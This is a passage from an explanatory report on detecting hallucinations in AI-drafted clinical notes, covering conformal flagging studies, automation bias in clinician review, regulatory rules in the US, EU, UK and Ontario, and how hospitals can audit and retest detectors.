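Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran the most relevant clinical test of conformal flagging. The two higher error rates in the precision table come from their data. They used Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of five kinds of text. GPT-5-mini graded each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and the sentence's score was the average of those grades. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels.

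The team set the threshold so that no more than 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. The precision column is calculated from their results.

| Text summarised | Sentences unsupported | Sentences flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | Summaries with a missed hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 28% | 12.2% |
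| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% | 12.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 22% | 5.7% |
| Multi-note discharge records | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 36% | 12.8% |
| Research papers | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 49% | 6.8% |

The method met its target on all five. Without calibration, the usual threshold of 0.5 missed the target in five of seven combinations of detector and dataset. But 15% is a loose limit for a clinic, and Bedi and colleagues don't present it as a clinical recommendation.

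The X-ray summaries had the fewest missed hallucinations per summary but the lowest sensitivity. They average only about five sentences, so most have no hallucination to miss. A hospital that wants to limit the share of hallucinations missed should calibrate on that share directly.

The workload depended heavily on the choice of judge. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, the method had to flag every sentence in the summaries of consultations and hospital stays. For the same two kinds of text, changing the summariser from Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini raised the share of sentences flagged from about 14% to between 37% and 62%, even after recalibration. When the team calibrated on short discharge records and tested on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had a missed hallucination, above the 15% limit.

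The system can instead abstain, withholding a whole summary that looks unreliable. To meet the same target, abstention rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many without hallucinations. Flagging sentences seems clearly better for long documents, since one doubtful sentence is a poor reason to discard a good draft.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which instead removes individual claims that fall below a calibrated confidence threshold. The more common errors are, the more output a system has to withhold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target error rate is α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its outputs. For the model in the ClinTrace study with 38% of its sentences not fully supported, even a perfect detector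 would have to withhold 31% of all its sentences to reach a 10% error rate.

Real detectors withhold much more than this minimum. On the X-ray reports in Shrestha and Kim's study, about 20% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 15% of Llama 4 Maverick's were wrong. Limiting errors to 10% of accepted extractions therefore required withholding at least 11% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 6% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but the study withheld 59.3% and 19.6%. In the test half of the data, about 12% to 13% of the accepted extractions were still wrong. Shrestha and Kim describe the limit as guaranteed, but they chose thresholds that just met it in the calibration half, leaving no margin for chance differences between the halves.

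### The limit applies only to the labels used

Most of the labels in the *CARE* study came from GPT-5, which is closely related to the judge. Two clinicians checked 46 documents, and the detector flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations they marked (88%). That figure counts a sentence twice if both clinicians marked it, so it covers only 53 different sentences, and 29 of the documents were also in the calibration set. In the consultation summaries, GPT-5 found only about half of the clinicians' hallucinations. The judge had given the highest score to seven of the 19 sentences that GPT-5 missed. In a simulation where the labels missed the same errors as the judge, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%.

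The danger is greater if the labels measure the wrong thing. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 970 generated reports with the X-rays from 97 examinations and accepted 39.4% of the reports. Earlier conformal systems had decided whether a report was acceptable by using CheXbert to compare its findings with those in the original report, but CheXbert's score had no positive correlation with the radiologists' decisions. The original reports were part of the problem, since the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97.

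The researchers then tested two conformal methods that choose a set of draft reports, aiming to include at least one acceptable report for 70% of examinations. They calibrated both with CheXbert and checked the results against the radiologists' labels. One method chose about five of the ten drafts and fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%. The other reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning nearly all ten, which is little help to a radiologist who wants a single report. Even when calibrated on the radiologists' labels, the second method found a usable threshold in at most six of 100 random splits.

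Calibration doesn't measure whether claims cite the right evidence, even when every support label is correct. Suppose 1,000 claims each have a 1% score and clinicians find that exactly ten are unsupported. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but 200 of the other 990 claims could cite a note from the wrong admission, as with the warfarin note from 2024. The hospital still needs the separate count of correct citations from its validation test.

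## Does clinician review catch the remaining errors?

A detector with a well-chosen threshold still misses some unsupported claims. Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs the note to catch these and to decide what to do about the claims the detector flags. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch only some errors in AI output. Links to the source can help a great deal, although the best evidence for this comes from lay readers.

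### Trials with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors planted in three of the six.

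Physicians whose ChatGPT advice included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the first group was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

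The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. But bad advice can do harm by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very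 experienced ones. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but clinicians who review AI-written notes also read a long run of correct sentences before meeting a wrong one.

However, some evidence from routine care suggests that physicians don't copy chatbot content wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the physicians were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. But one copied error, such as a wrong dose, would barely change the overall character of a note, so this comparison can't show whether the physicians caught such errors.

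### Editing is not the same as finding errors

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied a task much closer to reviewing a clinical draft. At NYU Langone Health, ten resident physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays, each lasting four to eight days. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by a language model, and the residents were not told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit.

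The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Their edits altered the meaning of the model's accounts by 2.4% and the physicians' by 4.9%. Eight hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) then compared the edited versions. They rated the model's accounts, which had been edited less, as more complete and about equally concise and cohesive, but about one point worse on a 10-point scale for confabulations (hallucinations).

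A hospital that judged drafts by how much editing they needed would have reached the opposite conclusion. The study doesn't show how many hallucinations the residents removed, because the hospitalists rated only the edited versions. The time limit probably mattered too, as Small and colleagues acknowledge.

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 of them and found that clinicians in live pilots edited almost every draft before sending it. The studies often measured editing by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, rewriting a greeting counts as a much larger edit than restoring a missing "no". Clinicians can also edit a draft to add missing context. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, covered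 in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the editing work.

Surveys of clinicians can't show how many errors review misses, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed. A doctor who reports few errors may have a good scribe or may be reading carelessly. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, 141 of whom were using AI scribes. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

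### Does a link to the source help?

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested an interface that links phrases in a summary to passages in the source. When a reader hovers over a phrase, the software highlights the matching passage. A missing link suggests the phrase may have no basis in the source.

The analysis covered 20 people, mostly recruited from a patient and family advisory council. They answered questions about medical notes with the help of GPT-4 summaries, and had the links for half of the questions. In the first part, the summaries contained real hallucinations, and readers had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed to answer correctly. In the second part, physicians had already verified the summaries.

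| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 12.5% | 70% |
| Average time per question, summaries with hallucinations | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |

When summaries contained hallucinations, readers answered about five of 40 questions correctly without links and 28 of 40 with links. For verified summaries, the difference between having links and not having them could be due to chance. Readers could consult the note in both cases, so access to the source alone was not enough for them to catch the errors.

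Readers' confidence did not differ detectably between the two conditions, even though they were mostly right with links and wrong seven times out of eight without them. A hospital therefore can't judge its review by asking clinicians whether they are catching the errors.

The 70% probably overstates how many errors people would find on their own, because each question directed the reader to the relevant part of the text, a hint that a doctor signing a note doesn't get. A typical source was also only 300 words long. On the other hand, clinicians know more medicine than these readers did and might recognise an implausible claim without a link to the evidence.

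Clinical informatics fellows checked 159 links for ten notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning, and 12 incorrect. Most of the incorrect links came from hallucinations in the summary, where readers most need a good link. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a claim look better supported than it is, but they did not test this.

Thorough checking also takes time. Physicians typically needed 10–25 minutes to validate a 150-word summary and its links and propose corrections. The residents at NYU had ten minutes with the record and then three minutes to edit.

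### What happens to the sentences without a flag?

None of these experiments had clinicians review the same notes with and without a detector's flags. The closest is a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the Pakistani trial, the physicians worked through six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings from three models of different families.

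The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the physicians received both cues together, so the traffic light may not account for the whole gain. The traffic light also rated a complete recommendation, while a hallucination detector has to direct the reader to a particular claim. And the reasoning score doesn't measure how many planted errors the physicians noticed.

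Flags could also do harm if clinicians stop reading everything else. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, a the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct, and b the share of unflagged errors that they correct. Together they correct

s × a + (1 − s) × b

of all the errors. The detector reduces errors only if this is more than clinicians would have corrected without it. Suppose they would find 40% of errors unaided and correct 90% of those that the detector flags. The table gives the share corrected with a detector of 80% sensitivity and with one of 39%, the estimate for the first pass in the cardiology audit.

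| Detector's sensitivity | Clinicians read the rest as carefully as before | Clinicians check only the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 39% | 60% | 35% |

The better detector helps even if clinicians ignore the rest of the note, but with the weaker one they would correct fewer errors than with no detector. The 40% and 90% figures are assumptions, and a hospital would need to measure both during supervised live use.

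*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. A visible citation can likewise increase trust in a wrong statement. In 2026, the 2024 note about stopping warfarin would look like perfect support to anyone who didn't see its date.

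### What the reviewer should see

The reviewer needs to see the flagged claim in its original sentence, beside the cited passage with its date, author and admission. A few lines on either side of the passage would show, for example, that the clinician changed from a thumb spica to a wrist brace. If other retrieved passages conflict with the cited one, the screen should display those too. When the source does not address a claim, no passage can settle it, so the reviewer needs to know which documents the detector searched. The judge's written explanation should probably go below the passage, so that the reviewer sees the evidence first.

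Some parts of a note deserve a check against the source even if the detector does not flag them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that reported the thumb spica case, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the scribes' 565 notes. The failures were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented patient identity. Some notes of telephone consultations also contained a physical examination, which a simple rule could catch because the visit type is already in the system. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so invented identities may be less common in a system that fills in those details. The failure rate was 24.8% when invented identities and dates were excluded.

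In the UK survey, 38% of scribe users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more when the patient had a complex history. Those consultations are also good candidates for extra checking.

### Who decides a disputed claim?

The treating clinician has to decide what the note should say, and can't wait for a committee. Whether the source supports the claim is a separate question. Both answers need recording, as the losartan visit shows:

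| Claim | Detector | Clinician's decision | In the transcript? | Result for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losartan 100 mg daily started | Flags | Changes it to 50 mg | No | Correct flag |
| No history of kidney disease | Flags | Keeps it, knowing the patient's history | No | Correct flag |
| Ramipril stopped because of cough | Flags | Keeps it | Yes | False alarm |
| Patient has a dry cough | Passes | Deletes it as repetitive | Yes | Correct pass |

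If the hospital counted every kept claim as a false alarm, it would record the kidney disease flag as a mistake. Someone might then adjust the detector to stop raising such flags. When the clinician keeps a claim based on personal knowledge, the note should list the clinician as the claim's source.

If the clinician disputes a verdict, a second clinician can read the claim and the source without seeing the verdict or the first clinician's decision. A third can settle any disagreement. For claims from a guideline, at least one of the clinicians should know the specialty.

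Reviewers all need the same written rules on inference and on trivial errors. Fox and colleagues had one model review 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings. It confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Adding a second model, with a third to break ties, changed the share confirmed by only one percentage point compared with the stricter model alone. Clinicians may be less sensitive to wording than models, but a hospital would probably gain more from agreeing on its rules than from adding another reviewer.

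### Sampling the claims that passed

Reviewers also need to see some of the claims that passed, although misses are rare among them. In the earlier example of 10,000 note sentences with 147 hallucinations, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity passes about 9,389 sentences, including 29 misses. A random sample of 300 passed sentences would contain about one miss on average and would have a 39% chance of containing none.

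The hospital can find more misses with the same amount of work by sampling riskier claims more heavily. Suppose that sentences about medication and allergies make up a tenth of those passed but contain half of the misses. If reviewers take 150 sentences from that group and 150 from the rest, they can expect to find 2.6 misses instead of 0.9. The hospital can also sample more of the claims on which two judges disagree, since these had a higher error rate in the cardiology audit. It then has to weight the groups to estimate the overall miss rate, as in that audit. It should still combine several months of samples before drawing conclusions about a rare error.

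Reviewers should see the sampled claims mixed with flagged ones, without the detector's verdicts. A reviewer who knows that the detector passed a claim may be inclined to pass it too.

### Returning decisions to the detector's owner

Someone has to be responsible for the detector and receive every disputed verdict and its audit record. Free-text comments are hard to count, so reviewers need a fixed list of reasons for disputing a verdict. In *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, the treating physician logs errors in seven fixed categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions. The person responsible for the detector would add the cause of each wrong verdict after a replay test.

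Dangerous misses need a faster process. If a reviewer finds that the detector passed a wrong dose, the owner should search other recent notes for the same mistake before working on a fix. The owner must also test the fix on claims that were not used to design it, then tell the reviewers what changed. Otherwise, they may keep working around a fault that no longer exists, or trust a function that has become worse.

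### Measuring the reviewers

A reviewer can fail by leaving an unsupported claim in the note or by changing a supported one. The hospital can measure how often each happens by having reviewers check copies of past notes with known errors planted in them. These copies must stay outside the live record, where a planted error could harm a patient. The set should also include natural hallucinations from the hospital's own notes, as in a test of the detector.

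A test of clinician review also needs plenty of sound claims. Fox and colleagues gave a physician 21 candidate errors that their AI panel had confirmed and nine it had rejected, without saying which were which. The physician judged 29 of the 30 to be genuine errors, including all nine rejected ones. A second clinician judged all 16 items in another set to be genuine, including four the panel had rejected. The panel had rejected many candidates as trivial or a matter of convention, so the clinicians may well have been right. But someone who agreed with everything would have produced almost the same results. Items known to be correct would show whether a reviewer can recognise a false alarm.

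Two clinicians can also review the same live notes independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, six of which the first also found. This suggests that the first clinician finds about 60% of errors. If that rate also holds for the errors the second clinician missed, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they probably missed about four. This estimate will be too low if some errors, such as a wrong but plausible dose, are hard for everyone to see.

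The time a reviewer spends and the passages they open are easier to record, but they show only that the reviewer had the chance to read the evidence. A reviewer who spends two seconds on every flag is probably not checking, but even one who spends a minute may be missing errors.

### When review is not enough

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in three Taiwanese hospitals where nurses' review was not a sufficient safeguard for one type of data. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted handover notes from hospital records, and nurses had to review, correct and confirm each one.

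It is hard to tell from the logs how well this review worked. From October to December 2024, nurses revised about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts, with rates from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month. But the researchers did not classify the edits, so a revision could be a corrected hallucination or an added remark. Some of the counts also look unreliable. At Shuang Ho Hospital, each of the three shifts has the same number of revised drafts in October as in November, although the number of documents differs.

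The average time to complete a handover note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. The paper splits the new time into the model's drafting time and the nurse's review time. But in every hospital, shift and month, the drafting time is almost exactly 15% of the review time, and the standard deviations have the same ratio. The split therefore looks calculated rather than measured, so it isn't good evidence of how long the nurses spent checking.

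During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team told the model not to add new values and required nurses to review its output, but still judged the risk for vital signs "clinically unacceptable". They stopped using the model for that part of the note, and the system now displays the recorded values directly.

This was a sensible decision, because an invented temperature of 37.2 looks just like a real one and the real values were already in the system. A clinic could handle the losartan dose the same way. If the doctor prescribes it electronically, the software can copy 50 mg from the prescription into the note, so neither the detector nor the doctor has to catch a dose the model got wrong.

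## What do regulators and health services require?

None of the rules in this table specifically requires a hospital or supplier to save the passages that a detector's judge received.

| Rule | Status at the end of November 2026 | Effect on tracing a detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| US test for decision-support software | Binding law, with FDA guidance on how to read it | The clinician must be able to see the basis of a recommendation, but nobody has to save it |
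| US certification of record software | Final rule, in force from 28 December 2026 | Drops the duties to describe a model and manage its risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Requires logs, but does not list what a clinical log must contain |
| UK guidance on AI scribes | Guidance on existing device law | Relies on clinician review and local governance |
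| UK National Commission report | Recommendations that the regulator has accepted | Could bring monitoring after release, but is not yet law |

### United States: can a clinician review the basis?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software from the definition of a device, including some decision support for health professionals (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

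To qualify, decision-support software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth condition matters most for a detector. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, requires that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

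The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. FDA guidance explains how the agency reads the law and is not binding. According to the National Law Review, software should meet the fourth condition by explaining its methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language and showing the patient-specific context. The FDA also says that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical" and that the guidance does not address AI.

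A supplier that wants to stay outside device law therefore has a good reason to display cited passages. But the test concerns what a clinician can review while using the software. If a detector cites the 2024 warfarin note and the software discards that citation when the clinician closes the screen, nobody can investigate the error later.

Other exclusions in the same law cover administrative software and electronic patient records, provided the record software does not interpret patient data for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts a visit note for a clinician to sign probably falls outside device rules, but one that recommends a treatment would have to pass the four-part test. A scribe that writes "peptic ulcer disease" when the doctor never named a diagnosis is harder to classify. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that no federal safeguard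 exists to vet scribe software.

### United States: what happened to the transparency rules?

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. It is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. These include who built and paid for it, its intended population, training data, known risks and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

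In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 and keeps the privacy and security criteria, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). But it drops the source attributes and the risk-management duty. An attestation by the developer also replaces the requirement to test software on users and report the results.

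ONC dropped the attributes on the grounds that few clinicians looked at them. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians had warned against removing them. ONC is probably right about clinicians, who have little time to read about training data during a clinic. But the people who buy or maintain the tool have much more use for the information, so low use by clinicians is a weak reason to drop it.

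The 31 attributes describe the model and not its individual verdicts, so they would not have helped a hospital trace a particular error, for example by showing which warfarin note the judge received. Their removal does more harm to buyers, who must now ask suppliers for validation results themselves. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), many of the removed capabilities will probably depend on contracts from now on. Some commenters feared that suppliers would sell them back as premium features, and ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices.

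### European Union: logs, but from 2027 at the earliest

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In healthcare, these include AI in medical devices that require assessment by an outside body, and a few uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage. EU device law usually requires that assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk duties would probably apply to a detector built into such software, but probably not to a scribe that only writes notes.

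High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

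Of all these rules, the AI Act comes closest to making a detector's error traceable. However, it lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the log must help people identify risks and monitor operation. A supplier could record only the time, the model version and the verdict, and argue that this was enough. Such a log would not show whether the evidence was missing or misread. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since a false diagnosis can stay in a record for years before anyone notices.

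### United Kingdom: most scribes are not devices

On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on scribes, developed with NHS England. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's trade body, describes which products the agency considers medical devices. Products are medical devices if they are intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or if they act without clinician review, for example by placing an order. Those that only transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not.

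By the same reasoning, a detector that flags claims in a draft note is probably not a medical device, but one that rewrote a dose and filed the note without review might be.

Clinicians remain responsible for checking the output. Under the guidance, NHS boards should also ensure clinical oversight, training and sound procurement, and review any change in function that might alter a product's regulatory status. That review would not catch every important change, because a new judge model could miss twice as many wrong doses without changing the product's intended purpose and therefore its status.

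NHS England previously required suppliers on its scribe registry to hold Class I device registration. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to the new position, arguing that scribes influence care because they select what is important enough to include in a summary. It also warns that similar products could face different rules depending on how their makers market them, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. These concerns are reasonable, but the old requirement was weaker than it sounds, because Class I is the lowest-risk category and manufacturers generally assess their own products. NHS organisations can still require device classification when they buy a scribe.

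Oversight may become stricter. In September, an independent commission published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA has accepted them all, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), but this does not immediately change the law. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes proposals for continuous monitoring after approval, penalties for developers whose products fall short, and an "L plate" period of closely supervised use. It is unclear how much of this would apply to scribes that are not medical devices.

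### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario relied on procurement to check the quality of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers from which health providers could buy them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose those suppliers.

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. Medical professionals then assessed the notes that the scribes produced, and the auditor reviewed their comments. All 20 approved scribes had made at least one kind of error:

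| Error | Scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one visit | 17 |
| Missed mental-health details, fully or partly, in both visits | 6 |

Some notes recorded anxiety or "no masses found", although nobody had discussed either. Others added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests.

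These figures count scribes, not notes or sentences, so they don't give an error rate. Two visits are also far too few to approve a product. By the exact formula used earlier for misses, a scribe with no errors in either visit could still make errors in up to 78% of visits.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy. A bidder could have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still earned up to 437 points.

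Suppliers also produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. They could still have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If half of a scribe's notes contain invented content, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one note without any.

The auditor recommended live demonstrations, a minimum score for accuracy, and a sign-off feature for doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note. The first two would make the test much better. A sign-off would show who approved a wrong dose, but not where the dose came from or why a detector did not flag the error.

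A health-policy working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if there is procurement discipline and human review. Ontario's process lacked procurement discipline, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to rely on human review alone.

### Would heavier duties delay useful tools?

Developers argue that more regulation would keep good software from patients and clinicians. Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, which advises digital health companies, told HealthDay that federal regulations are "the single biggest inhibitor to true clinical innovation". The general counsel of Abridge, which makes a widely used scribe, called the proposed US changes a "necessary modernization". The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several parts of the final rule, although its members had disagreed about the transparency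 requirements.

Slow approval can hold back tools that save doctors time. HealthDay reports a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most saved more than half an hour of work a day. Delay can also harm safety directly, because patients remain exposed to a known fault while a corrected version awaits approval. The UK commission proposes letting regulators authorise certain changes in advance, as Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains. For a detector, the supplier and regulator could agree on the tests that a new judge must pass, and the supplier could release the judge as soon as it passed them.

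The argument is much weaker against a duty to save evidence, because saving evidence need not delay a release. At VeriFact's average of 2.2 claims per sentence, a 29-sentence note contains about 64 claims. If the judge reads 50 passages of 100 characters for each claim, saving the passages for one note takes about 320 kilobytes. A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day would need roughly 120 gigabytes a year. That is little enough to fit on a phone, so privacy is a more serious objection than storage.

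### How much should a hospital keep?

Data protection law in the EU and UK allows organisations to keep identifiable data, including audit records, recordings and transcripts, only for as long as they need it. Each deletion also removes a way to investigate an error:

| Deleted item | What nobody can find out afterwards |
|---|---|
| Audio of the visit | Whether speech recognition misheard the doctor |
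| Full transcript | Whether the search overlooked the deciding passage or nobody had said it |
| Passages given to the judge | Whether the judge lacked the evidence or misread it |
| The judge's original verdict | Whether a later rule overturned it |
| Model and document versions | Whether an update caused the error |

Audio is the most sensitive item and is needed least often, so it makes sense to delete it first, perhaps after a few weeks. The hospital could keep transcripts and audit records until the period for complaints and incident reviews has passed. For claims checked against the patient's record, it can store a link to each passage instead of a copy, but only if the record system preserves old versions of amended notes.

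Eastern Eye cites a University of Edinburgh study that found patients could be less willing to disclose sensitive information, such as substance abuse, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. Keeping transcripts for a long time could make them more reluctant, and anything they withheld would be missing from both the transcript and the note.

Access to audit records also needs limits. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a 2024 hospital breach in which an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers had not submitted the outside security reports or certifications that the auditor looked for. A hospital should be reluctant to let a supplier store its audit records without those documents, and should log everyone who opens the records.

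### Retesting after a change

A contract should name the versions of the detector's models and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. It should also give the hospital access to the old version for a while, since a replay test has to use the same judge model.

The hospital needs to retest after any change to the judge, its instructions, the search, the program that splits text into claims, or the scribe, and whenever it adds a note template, specialty or language.

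Both versions should check the same claims, and the team should compare them claim by claim. Suppose a test set contains 300 hallucinations:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 225 | 15 |
| Old version misses | 21 | 39 |

The new version catches 246 and the old one 240, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 15 new misses deserve more attention than the totals. If ten of them involve wrong doses, the hospital should reject the update even though overall sensitivity has risen slightly.

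The detector needs a different test when a guideline is updated. If the threshold for an operation changes from 55 mm to 50 mm, the detector should now flag a statement that gives the threshold as 55 mm and pass one that gives it as 50 mm. The team can write a pair of statements like this for every recommendation that changed. A detector that passes both may still be searching the old edition. The hospital should remove that edition from the live search but keep a copy, so that it can check whether last year's verdicts were right at the time.

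### What alarm and override rates can miss

Abridge told HealthDay that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after releasing a model. A hospital can similarly track how many flags its detector raises per note and how often clinicians override them. These figures are easy to collect, and a sudden jump is worth investigating, but they are a poor way to tell whether a detector has started to miss errors.

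Take the earlier detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and suppose that an update halves its sensitivity:

| Per 10,000 note sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 118 | 59 |
| False alarms | 493 | 493 |
| All flags | 611 | 552 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 81% | 89% |
| Misses | 29 | 88 |

Misses triple, but the number of flags falls by only 10%. Staff might attribute the drop to a quieter week or a better scribe, and clinicians might welcome it. The override rate would rise by about eight percentage points if clinicians overrode only the false alarms. In practice, they also keep flagged claims that they know to be true, and some dismiss flags without reading them.

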